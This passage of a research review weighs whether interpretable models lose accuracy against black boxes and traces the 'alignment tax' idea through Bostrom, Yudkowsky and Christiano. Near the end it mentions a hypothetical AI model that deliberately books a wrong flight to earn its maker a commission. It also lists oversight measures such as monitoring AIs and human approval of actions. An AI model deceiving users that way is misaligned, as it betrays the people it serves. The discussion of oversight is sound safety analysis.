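Noise also makes error rates harder to measure. On 500 test cases, the measured error is typically off by about 1.3 percentage points for a model with a true error of 10%, and by about 2 points for a model with a true error of 26%. As noise increases, the differences between good models shrink and random measurement error grows, and both changes favour the smaller class of models.

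Semenova and colleagues describe the process in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors vary more from one sample to another.
2. This variation widens the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new cases.
3. An analyst who checks models on held-out data notices the gap and switches to a simpler class.
4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio, so it is more likely to contain an even simpler model that predicts well.

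They proved some steps in this path and tested others. When they added noise to four real datasets, the decision tree depth that performed best on held-out data fell. On 19 datasets, simpler classes had larger Rashomon ratios, because the total number of models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class becomes more complex. They also added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets while keeping the class of trees fixed. The number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average, so the ratio can grow even if the analyst never switches to a simpler class.

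Semenova and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to expect black-box models to be more accurate in high-stakes fields with noisy data, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Their experiments on model choice compared shallower trees with deeper ones, and smaller collections of boosted trees with larger ones, and found that noise favours the simpler member of each family. A shallow tree can beat a deep tree and still lose to a forest, which is a black box that copes with noise by averaging many trees. They also acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments and that they have not proved tight bounds.

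The argument is much less useful when outcomes are nearly certain. People rarely disagree about which digit is in a clear photograph, so models can keep improving by capturing more detail, until they make almost no errors.

### Choosing the restriction after seeing the data

Dziugaite and colleagues require the analyst to decide what counts as interpretable before the learner sees the training data. That decision may depend on the task, the audience or separate data, but not on the training data. Otherwise, their conclusions about estimation error do not follow.

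Analysts often break the condition by looking at the data before they settle on a class of models. Breiman ran a random forest on the hepatitis records before he decided which column to keep. If he had picked that column in advance, his class would have contained only the models that use it. Because he looked first, he could have ended up with any of the 19 columns, so his procedure had 19 times as many chances to find a coincidental pattern, even though the final model was just as short.

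Similarly, the analyst who spent 28 days improving her points score may have tried hundreds of versions. You can't tell from the final four lines how many models she searched. She can still measure the finished score's accuracy fairly by testing it on loans she didn't use to develop it. But she no longer has a theoretical reason to expect a low estimation error just because the score is short.

Looking at the data can also help in ways that the model leaves out. In the model, H and H_I use the same records, which the analyst cannot change. But Rudin's team found mistakes in New York's electrical data because it could interpret its results, and Hoadley's colleagues built better columns from raw payment histories. Such work can improve the best achievable accuracy of both interpretable and black-box models. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open the case in which H_I depends on the training data.

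### The price of interpretability

Judging a model as either interpretable or not is also a simplification. A loan officer may find a four-line score easy to use, a 12-line score tolerable and a 40-line score useless, while a statistician may be comfortable with all three. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that people may judge the same model differently, and that someone may want to judge individual predictions instead of whole models.

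Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a matter of degree. They start from the idea that people understand a model piece by piece. A reader takes in a linear formula one weight at a time and a decision tree one question at a time. Each piece is a step, and in the simplest version of their measure, a model that takes fewer steps to build is more interpretable. The analyst then solves the following problem:

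find the model with the lowest error that takes at most K steps

Solving the problem for each value of K gives a Pareto frontier between error and interpretability. The price of interpretability is the extra error the analyst accepts by choosing a simpler model on that frontier.

They applied a version of this method to average test scores in California schools. An existing linear model predicted the scores from one column, the percentage of students who qualified for a reduced-price lunch. Its mean squared error was 0.122, on a scale where predicting the average score for every school gives an error of 1. The lowest possible error was 0.095. They improved the model in four steps:

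| Step | Error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add the district's average income | 0.122 |
| Reduce the weight on reduced-price lunches | 0.117 |
| Add the percentage of students learning English | 0.099 |
| Add spending per student | 0.097 |

The final model uses four of the ten available columns, and its error is only 0.002 above the minimum. Adding income did not improve the model by itself, but it allowed the next step to correct the weight on lunches. A method that always chose the largest immediate improvement would have followed different steps.

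The minimum of 0.095 is for linear models, so the example does not show how much better a black box might predict. The calculation also measures how well each model fits the data in hand and leaves out estimation error, so the four-column model could be slightly better than the ten-column one on new schools.

The price also depends on how the analyst measures interpretability. Bertsimas and colleagues give a small example in which a model predicts children's ages from their height and weight:

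age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The linear model estimates a child's age from standardised height and weight. It has an error of 0.25, the lowest possible for a linear formula, and takes two steps to build. If the analyst measures interpretability only by the number of steps, limiting the model to two does not increase its error. But the coefficients are confusing when read one at a time. Heavier children are usually older, yet the coefficient on body weight is negative because it corrects the age estimate for children of the same height.

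An analyst might therefore require each step to give the best prediction possible at that point. The first step, which uses height alone, then has an error of 0.42, compared with 1.13 for the height term of the formula above. After two steps, however, the error is 0.39 instead of 0.25, so the price of interpretability rises from zero to 0.14 with the same data and number of steps.

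## Do interpretable models predict worse on real data?

Interpretable models usually predict about as well as black boxes, or slightly worse, on tables with meaningful columns, but black boxes have had a clear lead on images and sound. We can't work out the difference in advance from theory, because it depends on whether the interpretable class contains a model as good as the best black box. Rudin thinks it usually does for high-stakes decisions, and several later comparisons on tabular data broadly support her. But newer neural networks, which are trained on large numbers of artificial tables before being applied to real ones, may again predict better than interpretable models on tabular data.

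### Rudin's argument

Rudin limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She writes that on such data, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often predict no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, as long as the features are well prepared.

Rudin gives several reasons to distrust reports of large gaps in accuracy. Changing the settings of one algorithm can affect its results more than switching to another algorithm. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have an incentive to pick favourable datasets, leave out strong competitors and tune their own method more carefully than the others. Efron had made much the same complaint in his reply to Breiman. Rudin adds that the standard programs for growing decision trees add one condition at a time without searching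 for the best overall set, and may use 200 conditions where five would predict just as well. Treating such a tree as representative of all interpretable models exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by using one.

Rudin also objects to benchmarks that give every algorithm the same fixed dataset. These benchmarks don't measure the gains that come when an analyst reads a model and corrects errors in the data, as her team did with New York's electrical records. She still finds black boxes useful during this work because they show the analyst roughly what accuracy is achievable.

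She wants whoever proposes a black box to bear the burden of proof. One rule she considers would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so they would at least have to try some.

Her position is easier to confirm than to refute. One accurate interpretable model is enough to confirm it for a given dataset, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody searched well enough. She also lets each field define interpretability for itself, and a broad definition makes an interpretable model easier to find.

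### Predicting rearrest and loan default

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, the secret court score, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. She compares it with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
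3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model predicts that a 22-year-old with two prior offences will be arrested and that a 40-year-old with two will not. According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS, which means the two models correctly flag about the same share of the people who were later arrested and wrongly flag about the same share of those who were not.

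CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it corrects the prediction for at least 1% of the training cases. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, without checking every list. Because of the penalty, an analyst may have to give up some training accuracy to get a shorter model, which Rudin accepts. She denies only that a black box must predict better than the best interpretable model.

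A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If they enter 130 items for each person and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Rudin notes that such errors seem common in COMPAS scores and have sometimes changed bail decisions.

CORELS's match with COMPAS is limited evidence that complex models predict no better than simple ones, because COMPAS is a secret questionnaire that experts designed by hand, and it may be much less accurate than the best machine-learning models. To support the stronger claim that interpretable models can match standard machine learning, Rudin cites two other studies of rearrest, one of which she co-wrote. They found the two kinds of method about equally accurate for many types of crime and many definitions of rearrest.

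Her second example comes from FICO, the credit-scoring company that was called Fair, Isaac when Hoadley worked there. In 2018 FICO ran a competition and told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on the FICO data.

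The organisers had not expected anyone to do this with an interpretable model, even though the company had sold additive scorecards for decades. Still, accuracy was not the only criterion for the prize, and Rudin was describing a contest in which her own team had done well.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran a much broader test, comparing seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They counted the additive models as interpretable because a reader can see the effect of each input on a chart, and they also examined the charts to judge how readable each model was. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the models' settings extensively, using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data for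 testing. This took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each model on each dataset.

They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. A model therefore doesn't have to be a black box to be highly accurate, but additive models may not match black boxes on every dataset.

Five of the six researchers had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which compared five additive models with six traditional ones. One of these researchers, Mathias Kraus, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced IGANN, an additive neural network that was among the models with the best combinations of performance and interpretability in the 2024 comparison. Rudin's warning about researchers who favour their own methods applies to supporters of interpretable models too, although the large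 search for model settings makes serious bias less likely.

Two members of the same group co-wrote *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2024), which found that interpretable models had an AUC 0.002 to 0.009 lower than leading black boxes. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of patients, the black box would put two to nine more in the right order. The loss stayed small even when the interpretable models used only 2.2% of the available information about each patient.

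Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her colleagues used a stricter standard of readability. Their interpretable models were typically small decision trees, a few simple rules or linear models with few parameters. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, members of the team suggest that people can follow about seven rules or nodes at most. The researchers compared models on nearly 100 classification datasets and found that on almost 70% of them, an interpretable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy.

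On the remaining 30% or so of the datasets, the black box was more accurate. The article doesn't report by how much, or whether both kinds of model were tuned equally. It mentions a loan-default model from earlier research that was just under 1% less accurate than a black box and simple enough for an average bank customer to understand. The 30% also depends on how the researchers defined interpretability. An additive model with 20 curves has far more than seven parts, so it would fail their standard, but Kruschel and colleagues would call it fully interpretable. Some of the datasets that seemed to need a black box may only have needed an interpretable model with more parts.

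The choice of interpretable method also matters. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome; four methods were in both groups. They searched systematically for good settings and trained models more than 700,000 times. They list no black-box methods, so their results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

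The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression consistently did best on numerical outcomes. The first is a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia records, and the second searches for a formula that fits the data. On yes-or-no outcomes, no method consistently did best, and the properties of a dataset, such as its size or how linear it was, gave little indication of which method would. A bank that wants to predict default should therefore try several interpretable methods before deciding that none is good enough.

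Billa and colleagues used sparsity and tree size as rough measures of readability, but they did not think there was an objective way to compare very different kinds of model. Their list of interpretable methods is generous enough to include k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases and gives no summary of how each input affects the outcome.

They also found an "interpretability tax" in training time. Methods that explicitly search for sparse models took significantly longer to train. This supports the resources reading of the trade-off.

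### A trade-off in bicycle traffic

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, found that less interpretable models predicted better, but only among models that were already fairly easy to read. The models predicted daily bicycle counts in four cities from weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the opening of temporary bike lanes.

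They ranked types of model by interpretability using rankings from earlier literature. Within each type, they ranked models with fewer parameters as more interpretable. For each type and city, they fitted a model with few parameters, one with many, and one with tuned settings. Tuning was fairly equal, since they tried 25 combinations of settings for every type except the linear model, which had none to tune.

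They then ranked the models by complexity and by predictive performance, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the less interpretable of any two models predicted better, and 0 would mean no overall relationship.

| Models compared | Interpretable models | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Tuned versions only | 0.38 | 0.20 |

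Among the interpretable models, each step towards less interpretability raised R², a measure of fit from 0 to 1, by about 0.004. The analysis showed no such effect among the black-box models.

Like Holte's experiment, this study shows that the simplest models can lose accuracy, not that the best black box beats the best interpretable model. The correlation for all versions includes models that the researchers deliberately kept small, and Rudin points out that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. But the correlation was just as strong among the tuned versions, so the small models do not explain all of it.

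Obster and colleagues argue that the interpretability scale's association with predictive performance helps to validate it. But if they judge the scale partly by whether it produces a trade-off, they can't also use it as independent evidence that the trade-off exists. They acknowledge that interpretability rankings are subjective and that their results apply only to bicycle traffic in four cities. They recommend the more interpretable model when two models perform about equally well.

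### Do people understand interpretable models better?

The comparisons above are based on a model's form, with the assumption that a short tree or an additive model is easier to understand than a random forest. None of them tested this assumption on the people who would use the models.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested the trade-off between accuracy and explainability on data from two real policy settings. They measured whether people could predict a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well people felt they understood the model. In some cases, black-box models were as easy to understand as interpretable ones. Overall, they found no direct trade-off and no clear advantage for interpretable models.

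They suggest two possible reasons. Interpretable models may be harder to understand than their supporters assume, and extra information about a model may confuse people. For example, a loan officer who receives 20 curves might do worse at naming the most important input than one who receives a short list of the inputs that matter most.

OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM* announces a study on the same subject. The study argues that an algorithm's mathematical form does not determine how well end users understand it. It found three broad groups of algorithms instead of a continuous scale and concluded that researchers should stop ordering algorithms by their explainability. If this is right, neither DARPA's smooth curve nor a detailed ranking like the one in the bicycle study describes what users experience.

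These findings weaken the case for giving up accuracy to get a model that merely looks simple, but interpretable models still have some advantages. For example, a refused applicant can check a points score for mistakes, even if she would have been no better than anyone else at predicting the result.

### Images, sound and text

The strongest case for black boxes comes from data in which single inputs mean little on their own. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, almost every pixel changes, but the photograph still shows the same bird. A rule such as "if pixel 412 is dark, predict sparrow" would be useless. The model has to combine many pixels into edges, shapes and eventually feathers or beaks. Similarly, one measurement of air pressure in a sound recording gives almost no information about which word someone spoke. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but a word such as "not" can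 reverse the meaning of the words around it.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on datasets where inputs matter mostly in combination, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

One interpretable model can fail on data that another predicts perfectly. Suppose a table has three yes-or-no columns, all eight combinations of answers are equally common, and the outcome is positive when the number of yeses is odd. No single column or pair of columns gives any information about the outcome, so an additive model with terms only for single columns and pairs can do no better than guess. A decision tree that splits on all three columns is always right, and with only eight leaves it is still easy to read. Recognising a bird, however, may require combinations of thousands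 of pixels, and a tree that covered them would be far too large to follow.

A single tree made almost three times as many errors as a forest on Breiman's digit data, an early example of the gap between interpretable models and black boxes. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major improvements in computer vision and that a sparse model of pixels makes no sense. INSEAD Knowledge goes further and says a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for applications such as face detection, self-driving cars and image-based diagnosis.

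Rudin's answer is to define interpretability in a way that suits images. People who identify birds often point to parts of a picture and explain what those parts resemble. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built a neural network that works similarly. During training, the network selects parts of the training images as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. A user can see the matching parts and how much each one contributed.

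Rudin reports that these networks are approximately as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on, though harder to train. The final calculation shown to the user is the one that produces the prediction, not a post hoc explanation, but a neural network still computes the similarities that go into it. A user may see that the network matched a patch of feathers to a sparrow but not whether the match depended on the pattern, the colour or the lighting. The networks therefore show that some interpretability is possible on images without losing much accuracy, though they are far less transparent than a four-line score.

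### Pretrained models for tables

Tabular data are Rudin's strongest ground, but a new type of model has made the competition harder. Most of the black boxes described so far learn each task from scratch. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, learns a general method of prediction in advance:

1. Its developers use random networks of cause and effect to generate a large number of artificial tables.
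2. They hide some of the outcomes in each table and train a neural network to predict them from the remaining rows.
3. An analyst gives the finished network a real table with known outcomes, together with the new cases.
4. The network predicts the new outcomes without any further training.

The bank could therefore give TabPFN 500 old loans and a new application and get a prediction immediately. This weakens one theoretical advantage of interpretable models, their lower estimation error on small datasets. A pretrained network is extremely complex, but training on artificial tables has already biased it toward patterns that are likely to be real, so it may not need a restriction to simple models.

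*TabPFN* (2025), an analysis written for statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that TabPFN beats all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. The analysis also compared TabPFN with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and so produces a short formula. TabPFN sometimes predicted better even when LASSO's assumptions about the data were correct, so LASSO's disadvantage in those tests must have come from the difficulty of estimating the weights from limited data.

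*TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using these pretrained models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Average accuracy was about 85–88% for the pretrained models and 83–86% for the trees. But both are black boxes, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. If the result held on datasets where an additive model equalled boosted trees, the additive model would be less accurate than the pretrained models by the same amount.

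Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a continuously updated benchmark that includes both interpretable and non-interpretable models. They kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined, rejecting many because they were duplicates, too small, flawed or not really tabular. They tested 16 methods, including the explainable boosting machine. They tried most methods with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, and the developers of the explainable boosting machine supplied the range of settings for it. Uneven tuning is therefore less of a concern here than in most comparisons.

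The leading methods were all black boxes. Pretrained models did best on small datasets. On larger datasets, boosted trees remained strong, and the best neural networks matched or beat them when the researchers tuned each network and combined several versions of it.

The main leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system that also ranks chess players. The expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is

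1 / (1 + 10^(−rating difference / 400))

A model rated 400 points above another should win 91% of comparisons between them. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000 by definition. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pretrained model rated 1,676, which should beat that forest about 98% of the time. The model ranked only 11th of 99 entries, and it was 115 points ahead of TabICLv2, the earlier pretrained model the team built it on. The models that interpretable models compete against are therefore improving quickly.

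However, an Elo rating is based on how often a model wins, regardless of the margin. A model that beat another by 0.001 AUC on every dataset would have an enormous lead in Elo, but a bank using it might not notice the difference. To find out how much interpretability reduces accuracy, an analyst has to compare the models' actual errors.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, made such a comparison on an American health survey with 442,067 respondents. They trained ten models to identify people who had already had a heart attack. At first the models used 39 columns, including whether the person had a diagnosis of heart disease and whether they had had a chest scan. Both can be consequences of a heart attack, so they make prediction look easier than it would be in a real screening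 programme. The researchers then removed those two columns and trained the models again. The table shows the AUC of six models:

| Model | All 39 columns | Two columns removed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
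| TabICL (pretrained) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The best black box had an AUC only 0.001 higher than the explainable boosting machine's. Removing the two columns lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly 11 times the difference between the best and worst of the ten models. This fits Rudin's view that the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

The pretrained models were also much slower to use. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. But the researchers didn't have to search for good settings for TabICL, as they did for the other kinds of model.

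With a single cut-off for everybody, the interpretable model identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. The researchers used the model's charts to investigate this unfair result and found that sex affected the predictions partly through combinations with age, general health and smoking. They reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to about 1 by editing the terms for those combinations and adjusting the baseline for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women gave almost the same result and also worked for XGBoost, a black box made of boosted trees, so the repair did not require an interpretable model.

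One survey cannot show that pretrained models have no advantage in general. Logistic regression came within 0.004 of the best model, so this dataset contained few complex patterns for a black box to exploit. TabICL is also older than the leading models of 2026. Datasets on which flexible models clearly beat logistic regression would be a harder test for additive models.

If pretrained models open a lasting accuracy gap over interpretable ones, banks and hospitals may again have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) warns that replacing more transparent methods with these models makes it harder to trust predictions, find errors and comply with regulations. Most attempts to interpret tabular models have used post hoc measures of which inputs matter, and these do not show how the network reaches a prediction.

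Another approach is to make part of the pretrained model readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such models with a formula that calculates each prediction as a weighted average of known outcomes. On 55 datasets, the modified models performed about as well as existing pretrained ones. A loan officer could see, for example, that a predicted risk of 31% came mostly from 40 past borrowers, and could look them up. She still could not see why the network treated those borrowers as similar to the applicant, because the earlier layers remain a black box.

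## Where did the idea of an alignment tax come from?

The idea of an alignment tax came from researchers who worried about AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Some of them already held the older belief that transparent methods perform worse. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a careful project to build a very advanced AI would normally take much longer than a careless one, and in 2019 Paul Christiano described what developers give up to align an AI as a tax. Neither had two actual systems to compare. Once researchers could test language models before and after alignment training, many began to use the term for points lost on those tests.

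### Transparent methods in early safety writing

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky used an imagined bank to explain the value of transparency. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford, and Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In their example, a rejected mortgage applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that its algorithm isn't given applicants' race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and in a test with ten apparently equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

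If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, the bank may find it nearly impossible to learn why this happens. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought that a decision tree or a Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities, would be "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might then discover that the algorithm was using old addresses in poor neighbourhoods. They wanted algorithms to be both powerful and transparent, and did not claim that a decision tree would predict worse.

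Bostrom and Yudkowsky came closer to describing a necessary trade-off when they discussed Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. If they had entered what they thought was a good move for every position, the machine would have played no better than they did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that the programmers "necessarily sacrificed" their ability to predict individual moves to get superhuman chess, though they could still expect the moves to lead towards a win.

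Understanding a system's design is not always enough to predict its behaviour. A programmer could read every line of a chess program and still be unable to guess its next move. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that the makers of a very general AI would have to check what it was trying to do, since they could not foresee everything it would do. That makes a readable design more valuable, but it doesn't show whether such a design would perform worse.

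In the MIRI post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser quoted their comparison of neural networks and decision trees from a version still awaiting publication. He added the claim about performance that they had left out, writing that many of AI's most useful methods are "among its least transparent", and called this part of "one common view".

Muehlhauser relied on two earlier works. Nusser (2009), writing about safety-related applications, had said that neural networks and other accurate methods are usually hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and linear models usually predict less well. Schultz and Cronin (2003) had plotted a few methods on axes of transparency and "robustness", by which they meant how flexible and useful a method was across many kinds of problem. Muehlhauser admitted that this was a tiny sample but thought the trend held more broadly.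 DARPA's chart, made 13 years after Schultz and Cronin's, had much the same design. Neither Muehlhauser nor DARPA compared the methods' error rates.

He nevertheless thought that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and above all in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He saw some promise in logic-based systems, in which engineers write out knowledge as statements with exact meanings and can sometimes prove that the system meets its specification. But these proofs take a lot of work. In one often-cited software project, engineers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system. A developer who insisted on transparency could therefore expect weaker methods, slower engineering, or both.

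As a remedy, Muehlhauser proposed investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque ones clearer. He also had doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was unsure whether this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He asked how much a system's transparency depends on the interface people use to inspect it.

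### Yudkowsky's two projects

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) compared whole projects instead of individual methods. He was writing for readers who accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, but doubted that aligning such a system would add much development time.

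The Arbital page describes two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing power:

- A responsible project builds an aligned advanced AI. It hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%.
- A reckless project cuts every possible corner and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on its abilities.

Yudkowsky's proposition is that the responsible project will normally need at least 50% more serial time, or two years more, whichever is less. Serial time is the time that passes between start and finish, as opposed to the total hours that everyone works. The claim can be written as

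minimum delay = the smaller of 0.5 × the reckless project's time and 2 years

If the reckless project takes two years, the responsible one takes at least three. If the reckless project takes 10 years, the responsible one takes at least 12, which is only 20% longer. The minimum extra time is two years for any reckless project that takes more than four, so citing only the 50% figure overstates the claim.

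The standard of care is also low, since the responsible project may have almost a 75% chance of failure. A team that wanted a 95% chance of success would presumably need more time. And the responsible team may have deliberately limited what its system can do, so the proposition is not an estimate of how long an aligned system would take to match the reckless one's abilities.

### Rockets, surgeons and bug-free code

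Yudkowsky supported the proposition with examples. He wrote that rockets would be far cheaper to design if nobody minded them exploding. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, probably spent well over 50% more time on each feature because they had to approve every part of the code. He guessed that surgeons take at least 50% longer to operate on a human than they would to perform a similarly complicated operation on a large plant if they were allowed to kill 10% of the plants.

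He thought a 50% delay was normal when a project has to meet even one strict demand, such as avoiding a single catastrophic failure or working the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance. An aligned AGI would have to meet several. The percentages are his own rough judgements, and he gave no sources for them. Some of the examples concern money instead of time. NASA's code cost 100 times as much per line, but a larger team might have written it without taking 100 times as long.

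Another reason he gave was that a team building an AGI without fully understanding it would have to take precautions everywhere, and most of them would turn out to have been unnecessary. Engineers often make a poorly understood structure safe in a similar way, by making every part stronger than it needs to be, as the Romans seem to have done with bridges that are still standing. If the builders of the Space Shuttle had known in advance that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, would be the part to fail, they could have strengthened only the seals.

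Yudkowsky then listed costs that he thought a careful AGI project might face. They include the following:

- The team lets the AI improve only small parts of itself that are fairly safe, and has to program the rest.
- It builds extra components for monitoring, perhaps including a separate AI that inspects the main one.
- It cannot rent computers from Amazon, because it doesn't trust an outside company with the code.
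- People have to approve the system's major actions, so it can work no faster than they do.
- Before the system acts, programmers question it at length about what it expects to happen, and slow it down to examine its reasoning.
- When something unexpected happens, the team stops and investigates instead of trying patches until the system seems to work.

Another cost on the list comes directly from the older debate about transparency. Yudkowsky wrote that developers "can't just toss in an enormous deepnet" in many trusted parts of the system, because a large neural network would fail the transparency requirements there. They would have to build something people could understand instead.

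This item does not require Yudkowsky to believe that transparent models must be less accurate. Suppose a team needs a component that decides which of the AI's plans require human approval. It could train a neural network in a week, or spend two months developing readable rules that work equally well. Even Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take this kind of extra development time. If no readable rules could do the job, the team would also lose performance, or have to do without the component.

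### Replies to the argument

Yudkowsky claims only that aligned systems take longer to build. He wrote that alignment "could be easy in theory and still take 50% more development time in practice", because the same is true of many simple-sounding requirements in new software. This is what this report calls the resources reading, so showing that an aligned system could eventually perform just as well would not refute him.

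A sceptic could instead deny that the reckless project saves so much time. The comparison assumes that a team can skip the alignment work and still build an impressive system. If some alignment work is necessary to make the system useful at all, both teams have to do it, so it doesn't add to the time gap between them. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and speculates that alignment could make a system more capable. Transparency could also save time, because a careful AGI team might spot mistakes that would delay its rival for months, as Rudin's team spotted mistakes in New York's electrical data.

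Another reply is that much of the extra work need not add serial time. One group could build monitoring tools while another trains the system, and later teams could reuse both. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for steps that must happen in sequence. A team can question a finished system about its plans only once that system exists, and can investigate a surprising failure only after it happens.

Yudkowsky's examples mostly come from fields where one failure can kill people or destroy an expensive machine. Developers of ordinary apps release them early and fix the faults that users find, so they spend much less on advance checks. If AI developers can safely work this way, the examples exaggerate the delay. But Yudkowsky was writing about systems that might first face dangerous situations after release, when a correction could come too late. People who disagree about whether developers will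 get a second chance will therefore disagree about whether an AGI is more like an app or a space probe.

The size of the delay matters most when careful and careless teams are competing. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn*, a post built around a list from July 2017, argues that careless groups will by default finish first and destroy the world, and that a safety-conscious group would need a lead of more than a year to prevent this. On Yudkowsky's formula, a lead of exactly one year covers the minimum delay only if the reckless project takes two years or less. A two-year lead always covers the minimum, but the actual delay could be longer. The post's author later warned that the list was narrow and contained only the first things that came to mind that day.

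### Christiano's tax

Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to an August 2019 conference talk in San Francisco by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. He credited Yudkowsky with the idea, although Yudkowsky's page doesn't use the word "tax". Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and said it was meant to capture the gap between an AI that reliably tries to do what he wants and one that is competent.

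In the talk, later published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Christiano separated competence from what he called intent alignment, meaning that an AI is trying to do what people want. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is incompetent but may still be aligned. A competent assistant might book the wrong flight deliberately to earn its maker a commission, in which case it is not aligned with its user. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described the tax as the "extra technical cost for safety" in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which shared the talk. He pointed out that Christiano had applied it only to alignment. The cost of teaching the assistant to read dates would therefore not be part of the tax.

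According to the Alignment Forum, Christiano distinguished two ways to deal with the tax. Companies and governments can pay it by accepting the extra cost and not deploying a system until it is aligned. Researchers can also reduce the tax until developers are willing to pay what remains. In an invented example, alignment adds 30% to the cost of a system and developers will accept only 10%. If better methods lowered the cost to 15% and an agreement between competitors persuaded each of them to pay that much, the two changes together would be enough, though neither would be alone.

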